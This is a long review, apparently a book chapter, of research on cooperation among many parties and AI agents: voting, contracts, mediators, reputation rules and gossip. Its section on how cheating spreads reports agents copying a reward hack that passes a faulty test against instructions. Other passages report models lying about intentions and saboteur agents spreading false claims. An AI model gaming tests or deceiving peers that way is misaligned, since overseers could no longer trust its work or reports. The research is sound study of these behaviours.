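Markets can serve millions of people because each sale needs only the buyer and the seller to agree. A seller who asks too much loses the sale to someone else, and other sales continue. Competition partly protects Krier's delivery truck in the same way, because it can take another street.

Within one street, however, the driver has to agree a price with every household. If 50 households ask for 2p each and the detour costs £1.50, one household could ask for 50p instead and get it, since the total would be £1.48. If two households try this, the total is £1.96, and the driver takes the detour. A single toll for the whole street would prevent this, if the street could set it without everyone's consent.

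Voting is one way. In the building example, suppose the offer of 0.6 binds everyone if more than half of the residents accept it. The chance of approval is 0.63 with ten residents and 0.97 with 100, so having more residents now helps the deal. This depends on the threshold. If the rule required three-quarters of 100 residents to accept, the same offer would almost never pass, because only about 60 of them would gain from it.

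Majority rule gets the building approved by making about 40 of the 100 residents accept less than their cost, and those residents lose 0.2 on average. It can also approve bad projects. If 60 residents have a cost of 0.1 and 40 have a cost of 2, the majority will accept compensation of 0.6 each, although the average cost is 0.86. An AI tool could help by estimating losses from house prices or noise records and proposing extra compensation for those who lose most. Such evidence would be better than residents' own figures because it is harder for them to exaggerate.

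Requiring everyone to take part need not leave anyone worse off. If the ten towns vote on a rule that makes all of them clean up, each can expect 6.8 if it passes, which is more than even a town that stays out of a four-town agreement gets. All ten would therefore vote for the rule. Dixit and Olson also outline a kind of coercion that restores efficiency in their model.

Residents might also agree in advance to accept votes they lose. If they join a club before they know which buildings developers will propose, each can expect to gain 0.1 per project, and someone who loses from one building may gain from the next. AI delegates would be well suited to running the hundreds of small votes and payments involved. The club would have more trouble keeping members who already know that they will usually lose, such as a family with an asthmatic child on the street most trucks would use.

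## How groups of AI agents behave with and without enforceable rules

The obstacles to bargaining among many people remain when AI delegates act for them. Willis and colleagues (2026) put large groups of agents into social dilemmas without any rules, and cooperation collapsed once users could copy whatever scored highest. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents enforceable rules and cooperation rose sharply, but their games had only two or three players.

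### Hundreds of agents without rules

Willis and colleagues had in mind AI assistants that don't know each other but share a resource, such as an online service that slows down for everyone when too many assistants send it requests. Crawlers competing to download training data have already knocked some small code-hosting sites offline.

The researchers asked three small, cheap models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write strategies for games lasting 20 rounds. In half of the requests, they asked for a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic", and in the other half for a selfish one, using words such as "opportunistic". The model described its strategy in plain language, then turned it into a program. This produced 9,216 programs, which could play each other in large groups without running the models again.

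There were three games:

- In the public goods game, the multiplier was 2, as in the earlier arithmetic.
- In the collective-risk game, each player could keep 1 unit or give it up to help prevent a disaster. Everyone received 2 if at least half of the group gave.
- In the common-pool game, each player took either a modest share of a stock or twice as much. If everyone took the modest share, each got 2 a round and the stock recovered. If everyone took the double share, each got 4 once and then nothing.

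Each program could see how many other agents had cooperated in earlier rounds, but not which ones. It could not send messages, make agreements or exclude anyone.

Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude, to see which agents would spread. In every generation, each user's agent played four games in randomly formed groups. The user then looked at one other user's results and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if those results were better. Occasional random changes kept every model and attitude available. The table shows averages for the last 100 of 2,000 generations. On the welfare scale, 0% is the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100% is the highest.

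| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Users with a collective attitude, groups of 4 | Users with a collective attitude, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In the public goods game, 65% means that players earned an average of 1.65 a round. The 4% in groups of 64 means they earned 1.04, compared with 1 if nobody had given anything. The 23% in the collective-risk game is no better, since a group of 64 in which nobody gives scores 24%. That score is above zero because 0% is the worst possible outcome, in which 31 players give and the group falls one short.

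### Why small groups did better

Willis and colleagues think the small groups probably benefited from group selection. If half of all users choose a collective attitude, about one in 16 random groups of four consists entirely of such users. These groups do very well, so other users copy them. With groups of 64, the chance is about one in 18 quintillion, so users almost never see such a group to copy.

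One of the paper's checks suggests that luck in group assignment is not the whole explanation. When each user played 16 games per generation instead of four, landing in a good group by chance should have mattered less, but welfare in groups of four hardly changed (63%, 57% and 90%). Another reason is that contributing to the public good reduces a member's own payoff almost twice as much in a group of 64 as in a group of four. Members of small groups also react to each other. A typical collective program from GPT-5.4 Mini contributes only if at least half of the group did so last time. If two out of four are contributing and one stops, the other stops too, and both lose, but if 45 out of 64 are contributing, one can stop without any of these programs reacting.

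The choice of model also mattered. In the common-pool game with groups of four, 84% of users ended up using Gemini, about half of them with a selfish attitude, because even its selfish programs preserved the stock. But in groups of 64, Gemini reached only 50% of the possible welfare even when every program had a collective attitude, so anyone who chose a model by testing it on four agents would have chosen the wrong one for 64.

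A larger population can help if the groups within it stay small. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund ends below 120, a catastrophe may wipe out everyone's remaining units. If the risk of catastrophe is 90% and all six players pay 20 in total, the fund reaches its target and each keeps 20. If one pays only 18, the fund falls short, and that player can expect to keep 2.2 on average while the others can expect 2. That player still does better than the rest of its group, but much worse than players in a group where everyone pays 20.

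When the simulated population was a single group of six, copying favoured the model that contributed least, and groups failed more often. When Huynh and colleagues drew groups of six at random from a population of 30, copying favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share, provided the risk was moderate or high. This is compatible with the earlier result, because Willis and colleagues enlarged the groups, while Huynh and colleagues enlarged only the population. The two studies suggest that AI delegates would cooperate better in many small groups than in one large one, which fits Ostrom's observation that lasting large systems tend to consist of smaller ones.

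Huynh and colleagues also found that AI agents may cooperate out of habit. Four of their five models paid roughly the fair share at every positive level of risk, and four paid even when the risk was zero and paying was a waste. Most paid less at zero risk when the instructions said that only their own final cash mattered, so a user can weaken this kind of cooperation with one sentence.

### Four rules for two or three agents

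Tewolde and colleagues gave agents such an instruction from the start, telling each to maximise its own points. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each set a price from $2 to $5. If both choose $5, each earns 5, but a seller who drops to $4 earns 6 and leaves the other with 2. Each seller therefore has a reason to undercut the other until both charge $2.

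The agents played each game without any rule and then under four kinds of rule:

- Under repetition, the same agents met again and again, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
- Under reputation, agents changed partners every round and saw each new partner's recent record.
- Under mediation, an agent could delegate its decision to a mediator, which acted for everyone who delegated by a plan announced in advance.
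- Under contracts, agents could agree on enforced payments that depended on what each of them did.

The agents wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts, then voted on which to use. Every combination of models played three times. In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Rule | Welfare with all six models equally common | Welfare after selection |
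|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 23% | not simulated |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | not simulated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without a rule, the newer models defected nearly every time, whether or not they used reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, still cooperated about half the time in most games.

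Reputation was the weakest rule, even though in theory it can support full cooperation. The agents punished bad records but did not reward good ones. They defected 80–100% of the time against partners who had just defected, and they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Welfare was lower when agents could also see how their partner's earlier partners had behaved, and in a further test on the prisoner's dilemma, reputation worked better with shorter histories.

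Contracts produced the most cooperation before selection, but the models did not gain equally. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of the cooperative payoff on average. An agent can earn more than 100% by defecting against a cooperator or by receiving payments under a contract. Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56%, and Tewolde and colleagues note that it was sometimes too generous. An enforceable contract can therefore raise the total payoff while leaving a user whose agent is too generous with far less than others.

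### How a contract and a mediator remove the temptation

In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A player always gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

Now suppose both agents sign a contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 1.50. The payoffs to one agent become:

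| Agent's choice | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 + 1.50 = 1.50 |
| Defect | 3 − 1.50 = 1.50 | 1 |

Cooperating is now better by 0.50 in both columns. Any payment above 1 has this effect, since defecting gains exactly 1. If both agents respond sensibly, neither has to pay. Signing is also safe in this example, because if the other agent refuses, there is no contract and the game is unchanged.

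A mediator can solve the problem without transferring money. For example, it can announce that it will cooperate for both agents if both delegate to it, and that if only one delegates, it will defect for that agent.

| Agent's choice | Other delegates | Other cooperates without delegating | Other defects without delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate without delegating | 0 | 2 | 0 |
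| Defect without delegating | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating to the mediator is never worse than either alternative, and it is better than both when the other agent also delegates. An agent therefore doesn't need to trust the other agent, but it does need to trust the mediator to follow its plan.

A contract needs someone who can find out who defected and collect the payment. A mediator doesn't need this because it takes the action itself, but agents must let it control what they do. That is easy to arrange if the action is a payment or a data transfer, but harder if it is running a factory's filters overnight.

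Current models can often design mediators and contracts themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the mediators they proposed made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate, meaning that no agent could gain by changing its choice alone. Fewer did so in the other two games. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. Because the agents voted on the proposals, one good proposal was often enough for the whole group.

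### The same copying with opposite results

Tewolde and colleagues simulated selection by starting with all six models equally common and then, over 1,000 steps, increasing the share of those that earned more. Without rules, selection eliminated GPT-4o, the most cooperative model, and welfare fell from 7% to 2%. Under repetition, mediation and contracts, it eliminated models that failed to cooperate, and welfare rose to almost 100%. They couldn't simulate selection under reputation, because partners changed every round and no pairing of models had a fixed payoff.

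When users copy successful agents, they can destroy cooperation or spread it, depending on which behavior earns more. In the large groups that Willis and colleagues studied, free riding earned more, so free riders spread. If a contract makes defecting cost more than it gains, users who care only about money will choose agents that cooperate.

CoopEval tested selection among only six general-purpose models. A company might build an agent to find loopholes in contracts or to propose mediators that favour it, and Tewolde and colleagues list tests of purpose-built agents as future work. They also note that their rules make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it. If every agent expects the others to reject the contract and defect, none can do better by accepting it alone.

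### From three agents to sixty-four

Contracts or mediators that work for three agents may fail for 64, for the same reasons that voluntary agreements are difficult among people. The two studies together therefore don't show that either would make the groups of 64 cooperate.

Suppose a mediator for the public goods game contributes for everyone if every agent delegates, and otherwise for nobody. Delegating is still never worse than staying out. But if each agent independently fails to delegate 5% of the time, because of a bug or a cautious user, all of them will delegate 86% of the time in a group of three and only 4% of the time in a group of 64. Such failures are realistic, since GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B had trouble delegating consistently in CoopEval.

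The designer could let the mediator go ahead with any 60 agents, which would raise its chance of success to 78%. But if exactly 60 contribute, each earns 1.88 while each of the four outsiders earns 2.88, so agents have a reason to stay out, as the towns around the polluted lake did. A contract has a similar weakness, because it binds only the agents that sign.

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested rules in a market simulation with a larger population. Eighteen self-interested DeepSeek-V3 agents each produced one of three goods and needed the other two, so they had to barter with their seven to nine neighbours. Swapping one unit each left both sides 2 better off, but an agent could also take the other's goods and deliver nothing. All agents could send messages and remember how their partners had behaved. Ng and Shen then added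 agents that always cheated, four after round 50, four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150, so that 16 of the final 34 agents were cheats.

| Rule added to messages and memory | Average total payoff per honest agent over 200 rounds |
|---|---|
| Mediator that carries out trades for agents that delegate | 1,556 |
| Public scores, with freedom to change neighbours | 1,352 |
| Automatic warnings, fines and suspensions | 1,288 |
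| None | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty of 6 for breach | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores only | 1,105 |
| Complaints to a judge, with a filing fee | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish others | 685 |

Unlike the groups of 64 described above, the market did not collapse without formal rules. Its agents could remember which agents had cheated them and refuse to trade with those agents again, whereas a contributor to a public good can't withhold it from one free rider.

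Mediation did best here as well, but contracts did slightly worse than no rule at all, although in theory they should have protected honest agents. Agents had to propose, review and sign each contract, while mediation required only one decision per trade. They completed 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 without a rule. They also broke 21% of the contracts that fell due, even though the penalty was twice what a unit was worth to the agent that consumed it. CoopEval's agents needed only one contract for a whole game, which may explain why contracts did better there.

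Ng and Shen also instructed language models to sabotage the market. The most damaging saboteurs sent private messages that combined real trades with claims nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. Honest agents' payoffs under mediation fell by 13.3% but stayed positive. However, each version of the experiment ran only once, and the crudest sabotage instructions raised honest agents' payoffs by 14%, so chance could account for differences of this size, including the 7% gap between contracts and no rule. The 29% advantage of mediation is more convincing, but that experiment also needs repeating.

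Although the market had up to 34 agents, each mediated trade involved only two. The experiment shows that a simple rule for pairs can keep working as more agents join, including hostile ones, but not that a mediator can get 34 agents to agree on one shared good.

Other experiments support making cheating unprofitable in advance. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) compared markets that relied on reputation with markets that also used escrow, in which sellers could lose money for deceiving buyers. It reports higher and steadier welfare with escrow. Reputation alone could not stop sellers from cheating near the end of the simulation, when it was about to become worthless, but the threat of losing money in escrow still could.

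Punishment that agents must carry out themselves looks less promising. People contribute about 12 tokens more in the final round of a public goods game when they can pay to punish each other. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), AI agents given the same option did not contribute more, regardless of model size.

### Rules about which agents people may use

Rules could also apply earlier, when people choose their agents. Madmon and Tennenholtz argue in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* that this choice is a game, because how well an agent does depends on which agents other people pick.

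In the paper's example, two companies choose agents to bargain over a contract. Each can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and the second company can add a tool that looks up market prices and strengthens its bargaining position.

| Situation | First company | Second company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice: both use cheap models, and the second adds the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Both use expensive models without the tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
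| The platform bans the tool: both use cheap models | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Both companies would prefer the second row to the first, but each would then save money by switching to a cheap model. Banning the tool raises the total most but leaves the second company 0.05 worse off, so that company might oppose the ban unless the first company shared some of its gain. A payment of 0.10 would leave both better off than under free choice.

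Madmon and Tennenholtz also show how a promise to pay can help agents coordinate without costing anything. Suppose two companies' agents can negotiate in ordinary language or in a fixed format, and the talks fail if they choose differently. The platform could promise a bonus to any company that chose ordinary language while the other did not. If the bonus is large enough, each company does better choosing ordinary language whatever the other does, so both choose it and the platform never has to pay.

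A platform can do this only if it controls access or prices and has a good estimate of what each option is worth to each company. Experiments by Willis and colleagues show how hard it can be to write such a rule. Their agents were programs that an operator could read and test before admitting them, so banning selfish ones would be feasible. But the ban would not have kept the stock from running down in the common-pool game with 64 Gemini agents, because the collective programs also depleted it. An operator would have to test agents in groups as large as the ones they will work in.

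### When nobody gains by defecting

Large groups of AI agents can fail even when they share a goal. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026), each member of a group submits a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. Members can't communicate. After each round they learn how far the total is from the target or, in some games, only whether it is too high or too low.

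Suppose ten agents are 30 short of the target. They hit it if each adds 3, but overshoot by 270 if each adds 30. The table shows how many rounds groups needed when they knew the size of the error and the models reasoned step by step. Games still unsolved after 15 rounds count as 15.

| Group size | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 10.3 |
| 4–7 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 14.6 |
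| 10–17 | 11.1 | 12.0 | 14.8 |

People also did worse in larger groups, but some reduced the problem by leaving the adjusting to others. In the largest groups, 19% of players kept the same number for a whole game, which no AI agent did. People's combined adjustments corrected about 77% of the error on average, while the models' corrected about 139% and so tended to overshoot. Unlike most of the models, people also got faster over successive games.

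These models are old by late 2026, and Maini and colleagues could train another model to keep its number more often. A single message, such as "agent 4 will make the correction", would also solve the problem, since no agent has a reason to lie.

Messages are less useful when agents gain by breaking their word. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), nine models made public promises before playing several games. In the volunteer's dilemma, where the whole group benefits if at least one member makes a sacrifice, agents lied about their intentions 35–41% of the time. The rate showed no clear trend between groups of 3 and groups of 10.

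Group size also affects the opinions and conventions that agents settle on. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) studied a simple coordination game and found that interaction could create biases that the individual models did not have. The effect of group size was uneven and depended on the model, but outcomes became predictable above a certain size. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how strongly agents follow the majority in groups of 20 to 500. In larger groups, the majority's influence was the same or slightly stronger, and the agents' own leanings tended to matter less. A large group of agents acting for users might therefore agree easily on something that few of those users want.

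### How cheating spreads through a network

Agents can also learn from each other to break rules. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could still cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

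Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours. One agent in each network was designed to cheat in every round, and another 64 always submitted honest code. On one problem, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat appeared to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%.

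Whether agents cheated depended on the earlier work they saw, not on the size of the group. When they could see no earlier work, none of 155 agents cheated in teams of 7 and only 2 of 159 cheated in teams of 256. A large network does, however, let one example reach more agents. The task mattered too, since all 3,055 submissions on a second problem followed the rule.

These agents did not gain by harming each other, so the experiment did not test a social dilemma. It is still relevant to coordination tools, because agents that can see their neighbours' successful deals can also see the tricks that worked. The instructions contained a clear rule, but the automatic test rewarded agents for breaking it.

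In smaller experiments, Vaid varied the description of the same cheat in a shared record of teammates' work. When the record labelled it "accepted", 96% of agents copied it. Adding a note that an audit had since reversed the decision cut this to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the rejected code cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that agents treat an "accepted" label as permission, while the code itself shows them how to pass a test that honest work can't pass. Catching a cheat therefore isn't enough to stop other agents from copying it if they can still see the code.

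Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. In the networks, they held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. In small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record had not yet labelled the cheat, but 82% did if the record already labelled it as accepted.

Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites other work in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so one good result doesn't show that a model is safe in every setting. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes tests the agents can't see, and proposes testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared record stops them from spreading.

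## Whether reputation still works when machines do the judging

In CoopEval, reputation raised cooperation less than any other rule. But it needs no contract or mediator, only people who treat each other according to past behaviour. AI could keep track of far more people than anyone can remember. It would also have to judge what counts as good behaviour and stop cheats from faking their records.

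### How often people must know a partner's record

Theorists study reputation with the donation game, in which a donor can give up an amount c to provide a recipient with a larger benefit b. The two never meet again, so the recipient can't return the favour, but everyone plays both roles many times with different partners.

Suppose helping takes c = 1 from the donor and gives b = 5 to the recipient, and people help anyone they don't know to be a free rider. Over one turn in each role, a helper loses 1 and receives 5, a net gain of 4. A free rider gives nothing and receives 5, unless the donor knows their record. If donors know it with probability q, free riders gain 5 × (1 − q) on average, so helpers do better when q is above 0.2. In general, helpers do better when b − c > b(1 − q), which simplifies to q > c/b. Powers and Lehmann describe this condition, and it is one of the five in Nowak's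 *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006).

Someone who knows 150 people in a town of 10,000 knows about 1.5% of the partners they might meet at random. For reputation to sustain cooperation at that rate, the benefit of helping would have to be about 67 times what the helper gives up. If a rating system covered half the town, the benefit would have to be only twice what the helper gives up.

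The condition assumes that everyone agrees on who the free riders are, and that donors can refuse to help them without losing their own good reputation.

### Four ways to judge a refusal

Suppose Tom has a bad reputation because he never lends anything, and he asks to borrow Maya's ladder. Whether Maya should refuse depends on the assessment rule that observers use to judge her. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) compares four well-known rules. Under all of them, helping a person with a good reputation is good and refusing that person is bad, but the rules differ on how to judge Maya for helping or refusing Tom.

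| Assessment rule | Maya lends Tom the ladder | Maya refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |

Image scoring counts only what Maya did. If she refuses Tom, her reputation suffers, and the next person she asks for help may refuse her. She is better off lending him the ladder, but if everyone does that, free riders get as much help as anyone else. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* summarises later theoretical work, which found that image scoring can't keep cooperation stable once people make mistakes.

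Under shunning, Maya gets a bad reputation whatever she does, and so does anyone who later has to deal with her. Bad reputations therefore spread from a few people to many.

The reputation rules known as simple standing and stern judging both allow what *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) calls justified punishment: refusing to help someone with a bad reputation does not damage your own. Both rules can keep cooperation stable if everyone shares the same opinion of each person. Stern judging goes further by making it wrong to help someone with a bad reputation.

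### How language models judge

People who ask an AI system whether someone behaved well may adopt its way of judging behavior. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, tested 21 models on 43,200 short descriptions of one person (the donor) helping or refusing to help another (the recipient). Each description included the recipient's reputation, and the model had to label the donor "good" or "bad". The researchers varied the names, the wording and the kind of help, such as money or food.

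Almost all the models agreed about recipients with good reputations, but not about people like Tom. Most approved of helping him, but they differed on whether they also approved of refusing.

Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 people playing the donation game, in which the recipient gained five times what the helper gave up. Each person always helped, never helped or helped only people with good reputations, and tended to copy whoever earned more. Everyone accepted the same verdict on each person's reputation.

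| Rule | Share of encounters in which people helped | Models close to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | 0.96 | Llama 3.3 70B only |
| Simple standing | 0.75 | Newer models in several families came closer to it |
| Image scoring | 0.51 | Several older or smaller models, and Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Shunning | 0.24 | None, though Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B fell between it and image scoring |

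Stern judging probably did better than simple standing because it penalises people who help everyone. Under simple standing, these people keep their good reputations, and if they become common, free riders can survive on their help.

GPT-4o came close to following the simple standing rule, but it sometimes approved of refusing to help a person with a good reputation, and this small departure was enough to make cooperation low in the simulation. Nearly all the models also judged people somewhat differently depending on the gender and cultural background their names suggested. The situation affected judgements more than the names did, and judgements varied most when the description was vague, as in "Liam needs help".

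When Pires and colleagues told models to maximise cooperation, the models shifted towards image scoring, which produced about half as much cooperation as stern judging. A company that wanted its AI judge to encourage cooperation would therefore do better to tell it which rule to use than to give it that goal.

The simulation assumes that everybody consults the same model and accepts its answer, which exaggerates the influence of any one model. All 21 models are also old by late 2026. More recent studies address different questions, and not all of them suggest that models are lenient. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, asked six models to predict how people respond when someone breaks a social rule. The models predicted punishment in cases where people expected observers to do nothing. Such a model might persuade a user to punish a stranger by wrongly suggesting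 that everyone else would do the same.

Individual records can also counteract prejudice between groups. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) gave agents arbitrary group labels and had them play ten rounds of a sharing game. Agents that had seen members of their group favour each other also favoured the group, even strangers with the same label. But when a person's own record conflicted with their group's reputation, the stronger models followed the individual record.

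### One shared verdict or many private ones

Stern judging works only if people agree about who is good, because observers approve of a donor only if they share the donor's opinion of the recipient. Suppose Maya thinks Tom is a free rider and refuses to lend him the ladder, but her neighbour Priya thinks well of him. Priya will judge Maya to be bad for refusing a good man. If Maya had thought well of Tom and lent him the ladder, a neighbour who thought badly of him would have condemned her for that.

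If people form their opinions separately, these disagreements become more common with each round of judgements. Suppose 90% of all opinions are good. Two people then agree about a third with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so after the next round only 82% of opinions are good. The share falls to 70%, 58% and 51% in the following rounds and settles at 50%. By then, free riders have good reputations as often as helpers do.

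Disagreements about Tom do less damage under simple standing. An observer condemns Maya only if she thinks badly of Tom and the observer thinks well of him, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The share of good opinions therefore rises from 90% to 91%. Image scoring avoids the problem because Tom's reputation has no effect on how people judge Maya.

The ranking of the AI judges reverses when people keep private opinions instead of all sharing one. In the simulation by Pires and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B's judgements produced the most cooperation when everyone shared one opinion, but almost none when opinions were private. Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose judgements closely resembled image scoring, produced a moderate amount in both cases.

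Murase and Hilbe prove that no rule of this kind can keep cooperation fully stable if people's opinions are statistically independent. Maya then can't use her own opinion of Tom to infer Priya's, so she can't work out which action will earn Priya's approval. She does best either to help everyone or to help nobody, and neither policy treats free riders differently from anyone else. The proof does not rule out a lasting mixture of several strategies.

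Reputation can fail to sustain cooperation even when everyone sees every act, if each person occasionally misjudges one. Under simple standing, bad reputations are so rare in this setting that when Maya thinks someone is bad, about half of the other people disagree. If the benefit of receiving help (b) is more than about twice the cost of giving it (c), she does better by helping even people she considers bad, to please the half who think well of them. Simple standing is therefore not stable here when b is five times c.

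However, people do not have to agree completely to cooperate most of the time. Murase and Hilbe's equations imply that if observers get 2% of their judgements wrong, people who use stern judging and form their opinions independently help each other half the time. This rises to about 90% of the time if gossip removes just over half of their disagreements, and to 98% if they agree completely.

These results favour one central rating system over many separate local ones, especially if the judges are strict. Even if everyone had a copy of the same AI model, the copies would need to share their records of Tom, because copies with different information about him would judge Maya differently. Larger groups find it harder to keep opinions aligned, so AI tools could help them do this.

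But a central system also gives everyone the same mistakes. If its model is biased against certain names, people with those names can't find a partner who judges them differently. Whoever runs the system also gains power over everyone's standing, most worryingly when a state scores its citizens. Where communities can't or won't share records, a more lenient rule is safer. Another option, from *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, is to replace "good" and "bad" with finer scores, so that one mistaken judgement matters less.

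### Gossip among AI agents

Agents can also align their opinions by telling each other what happened. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had nine language-model agents play the donation game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5. Each agent's goal was to maximise its own long-term payoff, and no pair met twice. After each encounter, the recipient could send everyone a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. The table shows how often four reasoning models helped.

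| Model | No gossip | Gossip, no known end | Gossip, known end |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |

Gossip failed to sustain cooperation when the last round was known in advance. A good reputation is useless after the final round, so a selfish agent refuses to help in it. Since everyone will refuse in the final round, a good reputation is also useless in the round before, and the same reasoning extends back to the start. Some simpler chat models did not follow this reasoning. GPT-4o mini helped 96% of the time even with a known last round, which is good for the group but makes the model easy to exploit.

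The agents could cope with some lies. Zhu and colleagues added two agents that always refused to help, praised each other and falsely accused the rest. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than these two because they compared the gossip with their own experience. Agents also needed more detail than a good or bad mark. Cooperation dropped sharply when the researchers replaced messages with a 1 or a 0 and did not tell the agents what the numbers meant. Several models did worse than with full messages even when they knew the meaning.

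These results are much better than CoopEval's, but the setting was favourable. Every message reached all nine agents, so they had nearly the same information, and each agent decided only four times whether to help. In Ng and Shen's market, the most damaging saboteurs spread their claims privately. Results for some models also varied widely between the five runs, and Qwen3's average of 69% has a standard error of 24 points.

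In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) trained ten agents by trial and error to gather apples that grow back only if the agents leave some on the trees. Agents could also use a beam to remove each other from play for a while. Without reputations, the agents stripped the trees and ended up with about 50 apples each. With reputations, they gathered more than 110.

Sharing opinions with the whole population produced the most apples, but also the most unequal shares. Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a bad reputation became a target for everyone and had little chance to recover. Sharing opinions only with nearby agents kept most of the gain without the extra inequality. But Wu and Silva assumed that agents shared their opinions honestly, and they directly rewarded agents for having a good reputation. The experiment therefore tests how widely agents should share opinions, but not whether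 a selfish agent would gain more from a good reputation than it gives up to have one.

### Judging people in groups

Lending a ladder helps one person, but contributing to a public good also helps any free riders in the group, so observers have to decide whether it is right to contribute when some members have bad reputations. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for rules that keep cooperation stable in public goods games with three or four players, assuming that everyone knows and agrees on each player's reputation.

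For three players, they found 128 combinations of an assessment rule and a strategy that stayed stable even when the multiplier was only 1.1. All follow the principle "all good, help; one bad, halt". Players contribute if both others have good names. If exactly one of the others has a bad name, a player with a good name keeps their money, and observers approve. These combinations achieved more than 90% of the possible gain from cooperation. Halting also hurts the innocent third player, but free riders stop profiting as soon as others identify them.

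The same pattern appeared with four players. In much larger groups, however, the principle would rarely allow anyone to contribute. If 2% of people have bad reputations at any time, a player's partners all have good reputations 96% of the time in a group of three, 28% of the time in a group of 64 and less than 1% of the time in a group of 256. A rating system could avoid this by keeping people with bad reputations out of the group, but people can't be excluded from goods such as clean air.

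Twelve of the 128 combinations have a tipping point. In the strictest of these, a player with a bad reputation can regain a good one only by contributing when both partners have good reputations. If 90% of the population has a good reputation, the chance that both partners do is 81%. If only 20% does, the chance is 4%, and hardly anyone recovers. Cooperation therefore spreads in a population that starts above the tipping point and collapses in one that starts below it. A wave of false accusations could push a cooperative population below the tipping point, and cooperation would not recover just because the accusations stopped.

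Wei and colleagues find that this danger disappears if observers do not wrongly condemn people much more often than they wrongly approve of them. Giving some people undeserved good reputations makes free riders harder to identify, but it also helps a population recover from a collapse.

The researchers also asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players in the three-person game, 50 times per situation. Both models mostly approved of contributing and disapproved of refusing, regardless of the other players' reputations, which is close to image scoring. When the researchers explained the theory or told the models to find a rule that resists free riding, both approved more often of refusing when both partners had bad reputations. But they only occasionally approved of refusing when just one partner had a bad reputation, which is the case that matters most for stability.

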